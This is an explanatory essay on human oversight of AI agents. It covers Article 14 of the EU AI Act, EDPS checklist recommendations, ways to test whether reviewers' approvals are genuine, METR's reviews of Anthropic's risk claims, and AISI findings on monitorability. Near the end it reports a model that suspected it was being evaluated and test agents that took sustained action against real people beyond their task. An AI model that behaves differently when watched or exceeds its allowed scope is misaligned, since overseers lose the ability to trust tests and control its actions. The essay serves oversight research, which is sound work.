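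Whether the recruiter can override or stop the agent depends mostly on when the emails go out. If they go out immediately and she stops the agent after 100 seconds, about 140 people will already have received rejections, and she can only write to them again. If they are held for two days, she can override any decision or safely stop the agent partway through, because no applicant has received an answer yet.

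*Regulating AI Agents* calls Article 14's assumptions naive, because people may be unable to follow an agent in real time, and stopping or reversing its actions may not be technically feasible. It adds that an emergency stop needs a trigger specified in advance, which is difficult when the agent faces new situations. That objection seems too strong, because a cap on rejections, like the pre-trade limits for US brokers, doesn't require anyone to predict what will go wrong. One could also read Article 14 as a limit on design, so that if nobody can oversee an agent at two decisions a second, the provider has to slow it down or delay its effects. No regulator has yet had to decide whether that reading is right.

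The Act imposes weaker duties on deployers. In the example, the employer decides whether to hold the emails. The provider must build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the employer to adopt, but *Regulating AI Agents* interprets the Act as placing no clear duty on the employer to adopt them. The employer must assign oversight to competent people with training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend it when risks to health, safety or fundamental rights arise. It could meet all of these duties and still send every rejection immediately.

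### Who takes the blame

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued in 2022 that these policies depend on abilities people don't have, because the evidence suggests that people are poor at recognising and correcting an algorithm's mistakes. He also argued that requiring oversight can do harm, by making a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt and by letting the agency and its supplier blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

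The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 fits this description. A self-driving Uber test car hit the pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. According to EDPS, investigators found that the driver's distraction kept her from reacting in time, and that Uber's design did too little to make sure she was supervising the car. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. She had neglected her job, but that job was to watch a system that rarely needed her, and experiments since the 1940s have found that people do this badly.

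Passi and Singh apply the idea to people who use agents. Users who remain formally accountable but can't see how an agent reaches its decisions are in a better position to take the blame than to prevent harm. The recruiter would be in this position if 7,000 rejections went out under her name in 83 minutes.

### Keeping the requirement and strengthening it

EDPS accepts much of this criticism but still wants human overseers, mainly because automated systems encounter situations their designers did not foresee, such as a road with missing markings, and may not detect that they cannot handle them. A person can use judgement in these situations, provided she has enough time and a usable way to intervene.

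It also discusses "institutionalised distrust", which Johann Laux, of Baum and Laux, proposed in 2023. Democracies don't assume that officials are honest and competent, so they have elections, courts and term limits. Laux would treat overseers the same way. An organisation would have to justify using the system, limit or rotate supervisory roles, and involve several people in decisions. It would also have to test its oversight, including whether the human role is genuine or symbolic, and publish the results. People harmed by the system could go to court.

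Green and Laux both want organisations to produce evidence that their oversight works. Green would require an agency to present this evidence, and win public approval, before it adopts an algorithm. Green and Laux differ more on what to do about weak overseers. Laux would add other safeguards, while Green doesn't want the overseers' presence to count as a reason for using the algorithm.

The EDPS takes a position close to Green's on that point. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises organisations not to put a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. That would rule out an agent that is safe only because somebody refuses one dangerous command a day, but not one that asks a person to choose between two acceptable plans.

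### What an overseer needs from her employer

Formal authority to override a system may have little effect in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result. But the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that they had too much work and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

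The EDPS checklist therefore calls for a formal right to halt the entire system on suspicion of a fault, without risk of reprisal. For an agent, the deployer should also name who holds this right at each hour of the day and give them a way to halt the agent without first finding an engineer. They may still decide wrongly, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June when they let the run continue.

Overseers may also put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending tended to do this, and were no more inclined to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's. If a company rewards its reviewers for clearing the queue, hiring more conscientious reviewers probably won't help much.

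Time is the most expensive condition to meet. The checklist recommends a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks during oversight. The second recommendation matches the flight-simulator experiment, in which people noticed failures well only when monitoring was their sole task. Keeping one person on watch at all times takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five employees who each work 1,700 hours. If they alternate between watching and resting to stay alert, it takes twice the hours and about ten employees. At the earlier rate of $100 an hour, the doubled hours cost about $1.75 million a year. Few deployers would pay this for one agent. They could instead rely on limits and alerts and keep somebody on call, but the limits must then keep the harm small until that person responds.

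EDPS also recommends rotating people between tasks so that they don't settle into a routine, and regularly testing their decisions without the system's help. These tests would reveal a loss of skill before an emergency does. Training should include exercises based on known failures. For an agent, a useful drill would start with an alert at an inconvenient hour and measure how long staff take to stop the agent, revoke its access and find any tasks still running. Few of ISACA's respondents said that their organisation regularly tests a shutdown process.

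For high-stakes decisions, the checklist calls for at least two independent reviewers, who help most if they don't miss the same errors. EDPS distinguishes between having a second reviewer check the first one's decision and having two reviewers decide without seeing each other's answers. Reviewers who decide separately are less likely to simply go along with each other, but this takes more reviewer time when the first reviewer would have refused the action anyway.

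Finally, someone else has to be able to check the overseers. The checklist calls for a record of every override, internal audits, and an independent audit that covers the people as well as the software. Its example sampling rate is 10% of decisions. After a failure, the organisation should look beyond the person on duty for underlying causes. It should also review its oversight procedure whenever the system changes, because reviewers may have learned to spot errors that the new version no longer makes.

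### Testing whether approval is real

In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a way to check whether a bank's human approvals are genuine. They sort agents into tiers by how much each does alone. At tier T2, a person approves every material action and can see exactly what it will affect. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure. At T4, the agent acts without approval, and software blocks anything outside its limits.

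An agent's tier depends on how people behave, regardless of its settings. If the logs show that reviewers approve by reflex, the agent is at T3 even though every action still needs a click. At T3, the bank has to show how quickly a person responds when the agent requests help, how long she takes to gain control, and what the agent does in the meantime. Hsu and colleagues also point out that a T4 agent with a well-tested way to fail safely may be less dangerous than a T3 agent with an unreliable human backup.

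Evidence for T2 includes reviewers' response times, how often they edit or reject proposals, and how many planted errors they catch. In an invented example, a bank measures three reviewers who check payment requests of about 80 words each.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to answer | 3 seconds | 25 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Requests edited or rejected | 0.1% | 4% | 4% |
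| Planted errors caught | 2 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

A request takes 19 seconds to read at 250 words a minute, so reviewer A can't be reading most of them. Reviewer C takes as long as B and objects as often, but apparently to the wrong requests. Response times can therefore show that a reviewer is careless, but neither response times nor rejection rates can prove that a reviewer is careful. If the bank set a minimum response time, A could wait 20 seconds and click without reading.

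Planted errors are the best of these measures because the bank knows the right answer. The software has to intercept them so that approving one does no damage. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. EDPS notes that screeners find out immediately whether they caught the item, so the test also trains them.

The bank needs many planted errors for a precise result. B's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. If one request in 200 is a test, it takes 10,000 requests to include 50 tests, and B would spend almost 70 hours answering those requests. Planting errors more often would be faster, but it may make reviewers more alert than they are in ordinary work, where errors are rarer. The test errors also have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who catches payments with an extra zero may still miss a plausible payment to a fraudster.

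An independent assessor can run such tests, but Hsu and colleagues note that even the strongest assurance of this kind depends on the bank's own approval logs. US banks have had less official direction on what evidence to collect since April 2026, when regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their model risk guidance.

### When agents cross organisations

A bank can test its own reviewers but not the people who oversee another company's agent. Policy proposals differ on who should be responsible for a chain of agents.

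The EDPS checklist is for EU institutions to assess their own systems, so it concentrates on roles and escalation inside one organisation. *Regulating AI Agents* focuses more on the gaps between organisations. The AI Act divides duties among the company that supplies the model, the one that builds the agent and the one that uses it. Each relies on information from the one before, and the builder may not learn enough about the model to design good oversight. The paper also argues that regulators need better ways to monitor agents and intervene, since occasional inspections won't be enough.

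Another approach would make whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for the whole chain. This makes sense when one company assigns all the work, even if some agents belong to suppliers. It doesn't settle the earlier case of the retailer, the supplier and the courier, because each runs its own software and nobody coordinates all three.

Each company in such a chain has to oversee its own agent, and contracts have to cover the rest. They could specify who may pause an order, whom to call, and how quickly the others must respond. Passi and Singh recommend that deployers secure access to incident records and the right to an independent review. Without these rights, the retailer might be unable to find out whose agent caused a delivery to go wrong. The law may not help, because the AI Act's duty to report a serious incident depends on establishing a causal link to the system, which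 is difficult when several agents contributed.

### Outside reviews of an AI company

Outsiders have begun to review AI companies' own claims about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims nobody intended. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The company claims only that its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

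In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

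The reason matters because safety that depends on limited capability lasts only until models become more capable. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model would attempt something catastrophic, a 1% chance that it could succeed if nobody intervened, and a 50% chance that monitoring would miss the attempt. If these are independent, the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 20,000. If a later model's chance of succeeding rises to 50% and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 1 in 400. To return it to 1 in 20,000, monitoring would have to miss only 1% of attempts.

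Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the monitoring without testing it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and they say its comments changed none of their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The section it reviewed concerns models that speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But private data allowed the reviewers to question a specific claim, and they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

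More access only partly solves the problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because AI companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. An assessor can check a bank's claim that its reviewers catch 60% of planted errors. But there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, so a reviewer often has to assess whether the company's own judgement is sound.

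### Agents that are harder to monitor

These reviews, and much day-to-day oversight, depend on monitorability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines this in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how far people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Companies often use one AI model to monitor another's actions and its written reasoning about what to do next.

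*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The paper draws on AISI's tests of advanced models before release. It describes a trend across several properties, so it doesn't give a rate at which monitors will miss harmful actions.

According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently in ordinary use, so good results on safety tests are weaker evidence. Deployers who test an agent before giving it more freedom have the same problem.

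An overseer who can't read everything an agent does has to rely on a monitor to filter what she sees. If the agent's reasoning text became less informative, the monitor would have less evidence to work with, and she might not notice because she would just get fewer alerts. Limits on what the agent can access would still work.

AISI has had to apply this to its own work. In August, it disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes AISI's three conditions for restarting them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring while the tests run, and a reassessment of how it designs them. On 1 October, AISI announced that it had made these changes and could resume most of its testing. OpenAI,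 by contrast, had restarted its tests in July after two days.
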